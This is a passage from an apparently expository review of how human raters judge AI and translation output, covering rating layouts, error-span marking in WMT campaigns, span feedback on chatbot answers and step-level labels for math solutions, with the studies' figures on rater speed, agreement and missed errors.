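| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People applied both labels least often when the labels shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people were satisficing, ticking one label that fit without considering the other. Or seeing the labels together may have made people think harder about the difference between them. People using the single screen were told to select whatever applied, while those using the other layouts answered a separate question about each label, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adding a screen.

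An earlier experiment complicates the satisficing explanation. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, reports that splitting the questions across two screens significantly changed the labels. Kern and colleagues report that people marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive on one screen and about 34% to 35% on two, the opposite of the later result. If people skip the second label when both share a screen, the single screen should have produced fewer offensive labels in both experiments.

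Order and fatigue may also affect ratings. In the later experiment, people who went through all their tweets twice applied each label less often when it came in the second round. Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Raters could likewise apply the last items on a long rubric less often.

None of this shows which layout gives the most accurate labels, because there is no agreed right answer about what counts as offensive. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts, so that a dataset doesn't depend on the quirks of one. In a rubric, it also helps to require a yes or no on every criterion, because an empty box doesn't show whether the rater considered that criterion.

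## What has machine translation learned from asking raters to mark errors?

Translation researchers often ask raters to find errors themselves and mark the words where they occur, rather than giving them a rubric that lists what to look for. They have also compared this format with simpler ones on the same texts. Much of their evidence comes from WMT, a yearly conference where people rate the output of translation systems entered by companies and research groups. WMT has changed its rating format several times, from five-point scores in 2006 to rankings in 2008, scores from 0 to 100 in 2017, and marked errors more recently.

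### One sentence in three formats

In direct assessment, a rater reads the original and the translation and gives one score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks every error, picks its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, from a list, and rates its severity. A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read, while a minor one is a matter of style, grammar or word choice. Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two formats. The rater marks errors as major or minor, without giving a type, and then scores the whole segment (the text judged at one time, usually a sentence or a paragraph) from 0 to 100.

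The table shows two bad translations of the German sentence *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* ("The dog ran outside"). The example and the ESA scores come from a tutorial for raters in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). The direct assessment scores and the MQM error types are illustrative.

| Format | "The dog walked outside" | "The dog stayed inside" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Score of 80 | Score of 20 |
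| MQM | "walked": mistranslation, minor | "stayed inside": mistranslation, major |
| ESA | "walked": minor, then a score of 80 | "stayed inside": major, then a score of 20 |

MQM raters don't give a score. A formula calculates one from their marks:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

The first translation therefore gets −1 and the second −5. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which gave stable rankings and still told the systems apart. Kocmi and colleagues found that a weight of 4.8 best matched the scores ESA raters gave after marking, so the formula is close to how those raters weighed errors.

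The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a text with twice as many errors gets twice the penalty even if it is twice as long. It also gives all major errors the same weight. In the rice example, the false claim about leaving rice out overnight would add the same penalty as five clumsy phrases. A segment with no marks gets 0, the best possible score.

### Professionals and crowd workers

In 2018, researchers claimed that a machine had matched human translators on Chinese news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines how such claims could be affected by who the raters are, how much context they see, and how people produce the reference translations. Freitag and colleagues examined a fourth factor, the rating format. They took ten translations of each text from WMT 2020, two or three by people and the rest by machines. For each language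 pair, crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 6, six professional translators scored them on the same scale, and six other professionals marked errors using MQM.

| Raters and format | Rank of the three human translations, English to German | Rank of the two human translations, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT raters, 0–100 score | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 (the other was not rated) |
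| Crowd workers, 0–6 score | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, 0–6 score | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals, MQM | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

The original WMT ranking had little in common with the MQM ranking for German, and for Chinese the two were negatively correlated. But professionals put every human translation ahead of every machine even when they gave only a score. So for ranking people against machines, the raters' expertise mattered more than the format.

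The professionals differed from the original raters in more than expertise. Three professionals scored each segment, but only one crowd worker did, so some of the improvement may come from averaging. The two groups also worked under different conditions. For Chinese, the original raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human translation in English instead of with the Chinese text, so a second human translation could easily lose points for being worded differently.

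The less expert raters may have favored literal translations. One of the German translations was an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could while keeping its meaning. It came last in the original ranking and fifth with the crowd workers, but professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. A rater can quickly match a literal translation to the source text word by word, and may treat that closeness as a sign of accuracy.

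The machine translations also fell furthest behind the human ones on accuracy, which takes the most work to check. In German, they received 3.3 times as many penalty points for accuracy as the two ordinary human translations, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. A rater who judged mainly by how well a translation read would therefore have missed much of the difference.

Freitag and colleagues point out that the human lead is easier to see with MQM than with plain scores. For Chinese, the lower-ranked human translation beat the best machine by 0.26 points on the professionals' 0–6 scale and by 1.41 points under MQM. But the gap between the best and worst machines also grew, from 0.14 points to 0.82. The human lead was 1.9 times that gap with plain scores and 1.7 times with MQM, so marking errors did not make the lead larger relative to the gap between machines.

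The professionals' plain scores and the MQM results ranked the systems in much the same order, but for individual segments the correlation between them was only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues conclude that plain scores from professionals are good enough for a campaign like WMT, but that MQM is needed when systems are close in quality. Reward models are trained on individual judgments, so the choice of format could matter more for them than for ranking systems.

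### A cheaper way to mark errors

MQM needs trained raters, and Kocmi and colleagues paid their MQM raters twice as much per hour as their other raters. They designed ESA to get similar results from translators or bilingual speakers without that training. They tested it on WMT 2023 English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one person, using a different group of raters for each format.

The median time per segment, averaged across raters, was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM. Pooling all the segments gave a smaller difference, 29 seconds against 38. ESA must be faster partly because raters don't have to choose an error type.

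The researchers judged the rankings against MQM marks that a separate team had made for WMT. ESA and the new MQM ratings each ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) the same way as that team's marks. Plain scores from the original campaign agreed less often and put the human translation in the second group of systems, while the WMT team's marks had put it alone at the top.

Plain scores may have put the human translation at a disadvantage because they are more sensitive to fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors that the WMT crew marked in it. Someone who gives a single number may react more to an awkward phrase than to a wrong meaning. But the plain scores came from different raters in an earlier campaign, so the raters could also explain the difference. The comparison between the original WMT ratings and MQM has a similar problem. On individual segments, plain scores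 matched the WMT crew's ratings about as well as the new MQM ratings did, though none of the correlations was high. They were 0.21 for plain scores, 0.19 for the new MQM ratings, and 0.23 and 0.25 for the two runs of ESA.

When Kocmi and colleagues ignored the ESA scores and applied the formula to the raters' marks instead, the rankings got worse. The scores evidently reflected something that the raters had not marked. Marking may still have helped by making raters look for errors before they scored, much as the checklist seemed to do in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

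### What raters leave unmarked

Raters can save effort most easily by marking fewer errors. The WMT raters marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment. The raters that Kocmi and colleagues hired, also professionals experienced with MQM, marked an average of 0.53 per segment in the same translations. The two groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order, but the researchers attribute the gap mainly to the raters themselves.

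This sixfold difference hardly changed the ranking of the systems. If a crew misses errors at about the same rate in every system's output, their order stays the same. But the average score was −7.1 from one crew and −1.2 from the other, so the same translations could look poor or nearly perfect depending on who rated them. We can't tell from the counts alone whether one crew was careless or the other was fussy.

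Kocmi and colleagues ran a clearer test by replacing part of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM raters marked 76% of these planted errors, and ESA raters marked only 56%. These figures look alarming because anyone who reads such a sentence will notice that something is wrong.

But ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM. In at least 30% of cases, therefore, ESA raters gave the lower score without marking the planted words. Many of them had probably seen the nonsense and didn't bother to mark it, because they could take off points with the slider instead. An unmarked error under ESA is therefore weak evidence that the rater didn't read the sentence, but it is still a problem for anyone using the marks to find out what was wrong.

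MQM raters have a different reason to leave errors out. They must choose a type and a severity for each error they report, while a segment with no marked errors needs no further work. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some raters skipped minor errors to save time. Two months after the first round, they had the same people rate the same translations again and checked how often a segment with marked errors got marks both times. For minor errors, the figure was 66.2% with MQM and 70.7% with ESA. For major errors, it was about 82% with both. These results fit the suspicion, but the difference is small, and raters may just be less sure what counts as a minor error.

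Later evidence also suggests that raters leave many errors unmarked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ESA marks from a WMT campaign with marks that highly skilled professional translators made using a new procedure. The WMT marks covered 21% of the errors the translators found, while the translators' marks covered 90% of the errors marked in the WMT campaign. The translators' marks covered only 65% of a second set of ESA marks. They either missed the rest or didn't consider them errors.

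Raters may also overlook problems that aren't confined to a single phrase. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), raters marked 2.31 errors per segment in coherent documents and 2.37 in documents researchers had deliberately made incoherent. They left about 16% of segments unmarked in both kinds of document. Their marks in the incoherent documents didn't cluster at the joins between segments, where the text stopped making sense. The raters may have read each segment separately, or they may have noticed the breaks and not known which words to mark. The same difficulty would arise with a chatbot response whose second paragraph contradicts its first.

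### The 2025 campaign

In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). ESA raters' average time per segment ranged from 23 seconds for Ukrainian to 101 seconds for Italian. Neither speed nor the number of errors marked predicted how well raters agreed.

The Ukrainian raters spent 0.3 seconds per word of the English original. At 250 words a minute, reading the original alone takes 0.24 seconds per word, and the raters also had to read the translation, mark errors and give a score. They must have skimmed some of the text. Yet their scores had a correlation of 0.64. Raters of English-to-Chinese translations took about four times as long, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.23.

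High agreement may partly reflect how easy it was to tell good systems from bad ones. For Egyptian Arabic, raters took 40 seconds per segment and reached a correlation of 0.96. Systems often wrote in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and several had average scores below 4 out of 100. A native speaker could recognize the wrong variety from a sentence or two.

A similar cue seems to have misled raters of Serbian translations. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the task asked for Cyrillic. A translation researcher who rechecked the marks found segments in Latin script where raters had marked every word as an error, apparently without looking for other faults. They scored these segments anywhere from 10 to 90. The wrong script was a real mistake, but the raters seem to have marked it instead of judging the translation itself. Two of the four affected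 systems were probably better than their scores suggested. Elsewhere, raters left obviously wrong or nonexistent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors.

The researcher then rated 40 documents again, this time also marking unusually natural, idiomatic passages. These made up 5.7% of the words from one mid-ranked system and 4.2% in the human translation, compared with about 1% or less for several other systems. MQM gives raters no way to reward good writing. ESA has no mark for it either, but raters can reward it in the score.

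The 2025 results also make it harder to judge a format by whether it puts human translations first. Human translations reached the top group in both language pairs rated with MQM, but in only 4 of the 13 ESA-rated pairs that included one. MQM raters may be better at recognizing human quality, but two language pairs are too few to show it, and the languages and raters also differed. The best machine translations may also now be as good as human ones. In the Serbian recheck, the translations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer errors than the human translator's.

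### Marking several translations together

Raters who overlook errors when they see one translation at a time might notice them if a second translation showed them where to look. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested this with professional translators who regularly did MQM work. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or said which of two was better without marking anything. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between people can't explain the results.

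| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which translation was better, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Agreement on which translation was better, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Consistency in marking shared errors, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% |
| Consistency in marking shared errors, English to German | 45% | 79% |

The agreement figures correct for chance. When raters chose between translations side by side without marking errors, their agreement was 0.24 in both languages, so most of the improvement for German came from combining comparison with marking. In side-by-side comparisons, raters agreed most on the shortest segments, which may mean that long texts are harder to compare.

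The consistency figures measure how often a rater who marks an error in one translation also marks it when it appears in another. For Chinese, raters working on one translation at a time did so only about a quarter of the time. Much of the apparent difference between two systems could therefore come from inconsistent marking. This inconsistency may also explain why raters working this way gave the two translations equal scores in only 7% of cases, compared with 17% for Chinese and 12% for German when they saw the translations side by side.

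Some of the improvement is almost automatic, because a rater who has just marked a wrong word in the left-hand translation can see the same word on the right and mark it too. But consistency also rose between translations that raters had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the raters' standards. Practice is another possible reason, because the raters had already marked these translations one at a time in 2023 before marking them in pairs in 2024.

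Seeing two translations side by side also seems to have exposed mistakes in meaning. Raters marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese texts this way, though there was no such increase for German. Part of the increase came from errors they had previously labeled as terminology or style. But when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that raters had not marked the first time. Contradictions between the translations probably gave raters a reason to check, as with the two rice answers.

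Comparing translations can lead raters to mark fewer errors. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate up to four English-to-Japanese translations on the same screen. Showing three instead of one cut the time per translated segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the number of errors marked per segment also fell, from 1.9 to 1.5.

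Raters who see three translations together need to read the original only once, which would account for some of the time saved. The number of marks may have dropped because raters had more to read and stopped looking sooner, or because they marked fewer things that weren't errors. Zouhar and colleagues found the new scores more consistent, but that doesn't show how carefully raters looked. Planted errors could have helped distinguish between the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include any.

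The researchers also found that a translation scored lower when it appeared beside strong ones, but only by about half a point out of 100. The human translation rose from fifth place to third when raters saw three translations at a time, although the scores around it were close.

Better instructions seem to have led raters to mark more errors even without a second translation to compare. In a smaller test, Zouhar and colleagues showed raters one translation at a time but gave them clearer guidelines, a more detailed tutorial and a score scale with labeled five-point steps. Raters marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 167 seconds instead of 151. The difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The extra time suggests that raters did more work, but the test didn't separate the effects of the three changes.

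WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare translations directly in its 2026 campaign, using a format based on ESA. Many language pairs would have no human reference translation.

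## Does marking passages in a chatbot's answer make raters read more closely?

Raters can mark passages in a chatbot's answer much as they mark errors in a translation. A mark is harder to fake than a click because it identifies a specific passage, which anyone can then check for a problem. In the rice example, a mark on the sentence about leaving rice out overnight is good evidence that the rater read that sentence and doubted it.

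Careless marking is sometimes easy to spot. *Cost-efficient Crowdsourcing for Span-based Sequence Labeling* (2023) compares crowd workers' marks with experts'. Some workers marked the right number of words in the wrong place, some missed passages altogether, and one marked a whole sentence where the expert had marked five short phrases. A buyer of such marks can flag very long ones automatically, but needs someone who knows the right answer to find the other mistakes.

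A precise mark doesn't prove that the rater read carefully. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers mark errors in short texts that language models had written from data such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. The workers had passed a qualification test and spent an average of 129 seconds on texts of about 118 words. The researchers checked 108 of the marks and judged only 49 fully correct. Another 17 had the wrong error type, and 31 were simply wrong. Some workers may have read carefully but misunderstood the data, while others may have marked whatever looked odd.

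A rater can also mark nothing. Under the guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of false statements in answers about images, raters who find no errors should write "No hallucination" in a comment box. The comment shows that the rater didn't skip the item by accident, but a rater can write it without reading the answer.

### Where marks fall

A rater who has to mark something can mark the opening lines and stop reading. *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a strong bias toward the start of the text in MS MARCO, a dataset in which people answered questions using short passages. Those people may have stopped reading once they found an answer, or the answers may have been near the start.

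Hofstätter and colleagues tested whether raters favor the start of a text. They had computer science students mark relevant words in snippets of up to about 130 words, and swapped the first and second halves of the text for one group. Neither group favored the start. Raters can evidently spread their attention over a text that short, but a chatbot's answer is often several times as long.

Some models make the most errors at the end of a long answer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, used software to check how well each part of a summary matched its source. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote long summaries of documents of about 8,000 tokens, the first fifth of its summaries scored 0.76 out of 1 and the last fifth scored 0.61. A Mistral model's summaries showed no consistent decline across document lengths, although at this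 length their last fifth also scored lowest, at 0.81. In the webcam experiment by Chang and colleagues, people paid the most attention to the early part of a response, so with a model like Llama they would pay the least attention to the part with the most errors.

A buyer can chart where raters' marks fall, but also needs a thorough check of some responses to compare the marks with the actual errors. In translation, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* reports that about half the marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment, compared with the 40% expected by chance. Without knowing where the errors were, we can't tell whether raters paid more attention to those parts or the translations had more errors there.

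### Marking what isn't there

Raters can't highlight information that an answer leaves out, such as how soon to chill cooked rice. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in seven fields mark errors in answers to 698 questions from Reddit. The experts recorded omissions by marking text that was present. One expert marked a sentence saying that a copyright "protects content" because it didn't mention the full range of creative works that copyright covers. The sentence was true, so a model trained on the mark without the expert's reason could learn to avoid a harmless sentence.

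Kasner and colleagues recommend combining marks with other methods when omissions or overall style matter. For example, a checklist question about chilling the rice would show that the advice is missing.

### Marking passages and then choosing

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) asked raters both to mark passages and to choose between responses. GPT-4.1 wrote deliberately difficult questions about restaurant and other business reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote two responses to each question.

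Four raters read the question, skimmed the source and highlighted whatever they liked or disliked in both responses. For each highlight, they ticked reasons, such as wordiness or a factual error, from a list the researchers developed in a pilot study. They then chose the better response and explained why. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per response.

The raters' 1,448 marks covered about 115,000 words, or roughly 79 words each. The instructions asked raters to highlight the parts that would let someone else check their judgment as quickly as possible, but many must have marked whole paragraphs. Marking a whole paragraph may be reasonable when it adds nothing useful, but it is weaker evidence of close reading than marking one false date, because a rater can see that a paragraph is long without reading it.

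Raters agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, because raters weren't asked to mark everything and might have endorsed each other's marks if shown them. That is plausible but needs testing, since Kasner and colleagues rejected more than a quarter of the marks they checked. Even in translation, where raters are supposed to mark every error, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between people's marks was at most 0.51 out of 1.

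Because raters don't have to mark every fault, they can also easily stop early. A rater could mark four faults in the first half of a response, never read the rest, and still have followed the instructions.

### What the extra 36 seconds mean

Raters took 455 seconds per pair of responses when they marked passages and chose between the two, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took when they just chose. CH-Wang and colleagues excluded unusually long or short times to reduce the effect of breaks.

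An average pair had about 10 marks and 40 ticked reasons. Even at one second per tick, the ticking alone would take longer than the extra 36 seconds, so raters must have saved time somewhere else. They may have made the final choice faster because they had already noted the faults. They may also have read less of the text or spent less time rereading it.

CH-Wang and colleagues think marking added little time because choosing was already hard. Raters had to read a difficult question and two long responses, then decide which they preferred. They spent about seven minutes on a choice, while the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent a median of less than two minutes. If raters who only chose were already reading closely, marking could hardly have made them read much more closely.

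The 9% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how much time marking would add to ordinary rating work. A rater who normally chooses in one minute couldn't mark ten passages and give reasons in another five seconds. That rater would have to slow down, which is what the buyer wants, or mark one or two obvious faults and move on. CH-Wang and colleagues ask whether raters read carefully because they had to compare two responses, and whether marking a single response would have been enough.

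### Closer reading or better rewrites?

The researchers used the marks to produce training data. They gave Llama its original response, the source document and one rater's feedback, and told it to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from start to finish. Each fix produced a training pair, with the newer version preferred over the previous one. The researchers trained Llama directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, and compared the result with training on the raters' ordinary choices.

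People made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' responses to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Raters' choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and the first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original response and the complete rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
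| A sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and ordinary choices means the model trained on edits would win about 73% of comparisons between the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. An LLM judge found a larger gap of 253 points over many more comparisons. The researchers tested only this 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether the method would help a frontier model.

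The improvement doesn't show that raters read more closely. Llama rewrote the response using the source document and a list of complaints, so the rewrite might have been better than either original even if the rater had read only parts of them. Most of the improvement over ordinary choices also appeared when the researchers trained on the same number of pairs with complete rewrites.

Researchers could test how much the raters' judgments contributed by having the model rewrite its responses with no marks, or with marks in random places. If training on these rewrites worked as well, the raters' marks would have added little.

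To test whether marking makes raters read more closely, researchers could put a false sentence near the end of one response in each pair, then randomly assign some raters to simply choose the better response and others to mark passages before choosing. If marking leads to closer reading, the second group should choose the response with the false sentence less often. CH-Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

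### An earlier comparison

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared marking parts of an answer with choosing between answers, using questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers marked text in a model's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were incorrect or unverifiable. For missing information, they marked the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that the answer should have used. This is a good way to record omissions, but it works only when the rater has a source containing the missing information.

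Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed much more often on whether a given stretch of text contained one:

- 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent;
- 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error;
- 85% on whether the answer was complete.

These figures don't correct for chance, but chance alone would give only about 50% agreement on the first measure, because workers had marked about half the sentence parts in the training data as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Much of the disagreement over exact passages may therefore be about where to start and stop highlighting.

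About 76% of the marked errors were irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and 24% were factual. Workers may have favored the first group because they could find those errors without checking the passages. But the instructions would also have produced a similar imbalance, because they told workers not to check text for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant.

The same group of workers also compared answers without marking them. Wu and colleagues trained one model on each kind of feedback, then had people compare the two models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained on marks won 30.5% of comparisons, lost 24.5% and tied the rest. That difference, about 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance. The model led more clearly on completeness, 19.5% to 9.5%. Its answers also had fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text, although it had been trained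 on labels for exactly those faults.

### Later results conflict

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct false passages in a model's answers about images. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Human raters found false statements in 55.5% of test responses from a model trained on 1,400 corrected answers, compared with 72.6% from a competing model trained on 10,000 ordinary preferences. But the researchers also changed the training method, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the corrections.

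More detailed feedback didn't produce better training data in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of AI-made images. Assuming the same labeling budget, reward models trained on overall preferences predicted people's judgments better than those trained on feedback about particular attributes. People preferred the images selected by each kind of model about equally often. The raters judged attributes of a whole image instead of marking parts of it, so this is only indirect evidence about marked passages.

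Marking errors doesn't guarantee that raters will agree on which answer is better, either. Experts recruited by Sachdeva and colleagues marked errors in both answers and gave reasons, but their agreement on the better answer averaged only 0.36 after correcting for chance, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. The study had no group that chose an answer without marking errors, so we can't tell whether marking raised or lowered agreement.

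### Information per minute

A buyer might still prefer marks if they give more useful information for the same working time. Rating times vary widely, even for simple judgments. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), faculty and graduate students took about six minutes per case to read everything and decide whether a response contained an error. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts took 15 to 30 minutes to choose between two long answers and justify the choice.

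| Study | What the rater produced | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Kasner and colleagues | Error marks on one short text | 2 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, marking | Marks on one answer, missing information and a corrected version | 6 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, choosing | Six comparisons among four answers | 6 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, choosing | One choice | 7 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, marking and choosing | About ten marks with reasons, and one choice | 7.6 minutes |
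| *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* | One yes-or-no verdict | 6 minutes |
| *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* | One choice with a written justification | 15 to 30 minutes |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show which format is fastest. The two comparisons made within individual studies are more useful, but they suggest different conclusions. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, ten marks with reasons took 36 more seconds. In the study by Wu and colleagues, marking one answer in detail took six minutes, as long as comparing four answers, so marking produced feedback on fewer answers in the same time.

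Per-item times also leave out training. Annotators in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) each needed a 45-minute individual training session before marking 60 passages, which adds 45 seconds per passage. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) describes a scheme of ten error types designed for ordinary people with one to two hours of training. Training adds less time per item when raters complete thousands of tasks.

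Counting training pairs can overstate how much information a feedback method collects. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method yields 10.4 pairs for each pair of responses, instead of one, making it more than nine times as fast per pair, but they caution against relying on that count. In their experiments, training on all 1,303 stepwise edits instead of 277 raised the Elo rating by only 14 points, well within the margin of error. Successive edits of one response share most of their text, so each new pair adds much less information than a judgment of a new response would.

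Choices can also inflate the count, because a worker who prefers answer A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C.

When raters mark faults in an answer, some of the apparent information comes from the passages they leave unmarked. Wu and colleagues trained one of their reward models on 15,438 sentence parts, and counted 8,059 of them as free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence because workers hadn't marked them. If a worker stopped reading halfway through an answer, the unread half would also have counted as free of those faults.

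## Does judging a solution step by step make raters check the reasoning?

Step-level annotation requires raters to judge each step of an answer, which should make it harder for them to stop reading halfway through. Researchers have mostly tried it on mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps and one mistake can invalidate the steps after it.

### A wrong step and a right answer

Suppose a cook uses 16 ounces of rice from a 64-ounce bag that cost $12, and the problem asks what that rice cost. A model writes:

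1. The cook used 16/64 of the bag.
2. Crossing out the 6 in both numbers gives 16/64 = 1/4.
3. A quarter of $12 is $3, so the rice cost $3.

The answer is right, but the method in step 2 is nonsense. It happens to work for 16/64, but the same trick would turn 12/24 into 1/4.

| Feedback | What the developer receives | What it reveals about step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "$3 is correct" | Nothing |
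| Pairwise comparison with another solution that reaches $3 | "This one is better" or "the other one is better" | Nothing definite |
| Step-level annotation | "Step 1 correct, step 2 wrong" | The method is wrong |

Outcome feedback doesn't need a rater if a computer can compare the final answer, $3, with the known answer, but it rewards the model for crossing out the 6s in 16/64 in step 2. In a comparison, a rater might reject this solution because of step 2 or choose it because it is short. Only step-level annotation has the rater judge step 2 directly. Even then, a rater who checks only the equation will mark the step correct, because 16/64 does equal 1/4.

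### The first comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on the reasoning, using grade-school problems. The outcome-based model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the process-based model learned to imitate solutions written by people. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But when the answer was right, the outcome-based model's solution contained a wrong step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the process-based model.

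The researchers also collected labels for individual steps. Raters saw a reference solution beside the model's and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every earlier step as correct and every later one as incorrect, so 1,560 judgments produced 9,856 labels.

A reward model trained on these labels did only slightly better than one trained on final answers. When each model picked from 96 solutions per problem, 3.5% of the first model's picks with right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. The model trained on final answers had apparently learned to recognize sound steps anyway. Its predictions matched the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues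 warn that this may not hold outside math, because bad reasoning is less likely to spoil the result in other fields.

Raters often disagreed, even on problems meant for children. The 19.8% is the average of two raters' error rates. Both reported an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. Some raters probably missed real errors, and others may have marked harmless oddities. In one solution the arithmetic was right, but the model had written that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The researchers count this as an error, but a rater who checked only the numbers would have missed it.

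### 800,000 step labels

OpenAI repeated the idea on a much larger scale with harder, competition-style problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had raters label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A positive label meant the step was correct and reasonable and moved the solution forward. A neutral label meant it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and all other steps were labeled negative. For most of the project, raters stopped at the first step they labeled negative. The researchers expected this to take about as much work as judging a whole solution, because doing that properly also means looking for the first mistake.

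The developer chose convincing wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from its current reward model. The reward model had failed to detect a mistake in each of these, so a rater's label could help improve it. This choice also made it easier to catch raters who pressed "positive" for every step. In the main phase, 74% of the labeled steps were correct but only 13% of the solutions were, so such a rater would have been right about most steps but would also have approved thousands of solutions that the developer knew were wrong.

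Before starting, raters had to label 30 solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called wrong. The researchers hired only those who agreed with their marks at least 75% of the time. They mixed more such test solutions into the work and removed raters whose quality fell too low.

Lightman and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among many solutions to each test problem. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, clearly better than those of a reward model trained on final answers. On recent science and math exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The researchers attribute DeepMind's weaker result to its small number of step labels.

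The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which both were trained on the same set. The model trained on step labels did better again. This is good evidence that step labels carry more information than a single verdict. But the experiment can't show that giving step labels makes people read more carefully, because the large reward model supplied them. Human labels would have cost too much.

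### Ways to label a step without checking it

Because steps are short, it is tempting to judge each one alone. Suppose step 2 had wrongly given 1/3 and step 3 had read "a third of $12 is $4". Step 3 would look fine to a rater who hadn't checked where the third came from.

A rater who has found several steps correct also has reason to trust the next one. If the first six steps of a solution were correct, the seventh probably is too, so a tired rater may glance at it and press "positive". This shortcut saves the most effort in long solutions, where careful checking matters most.

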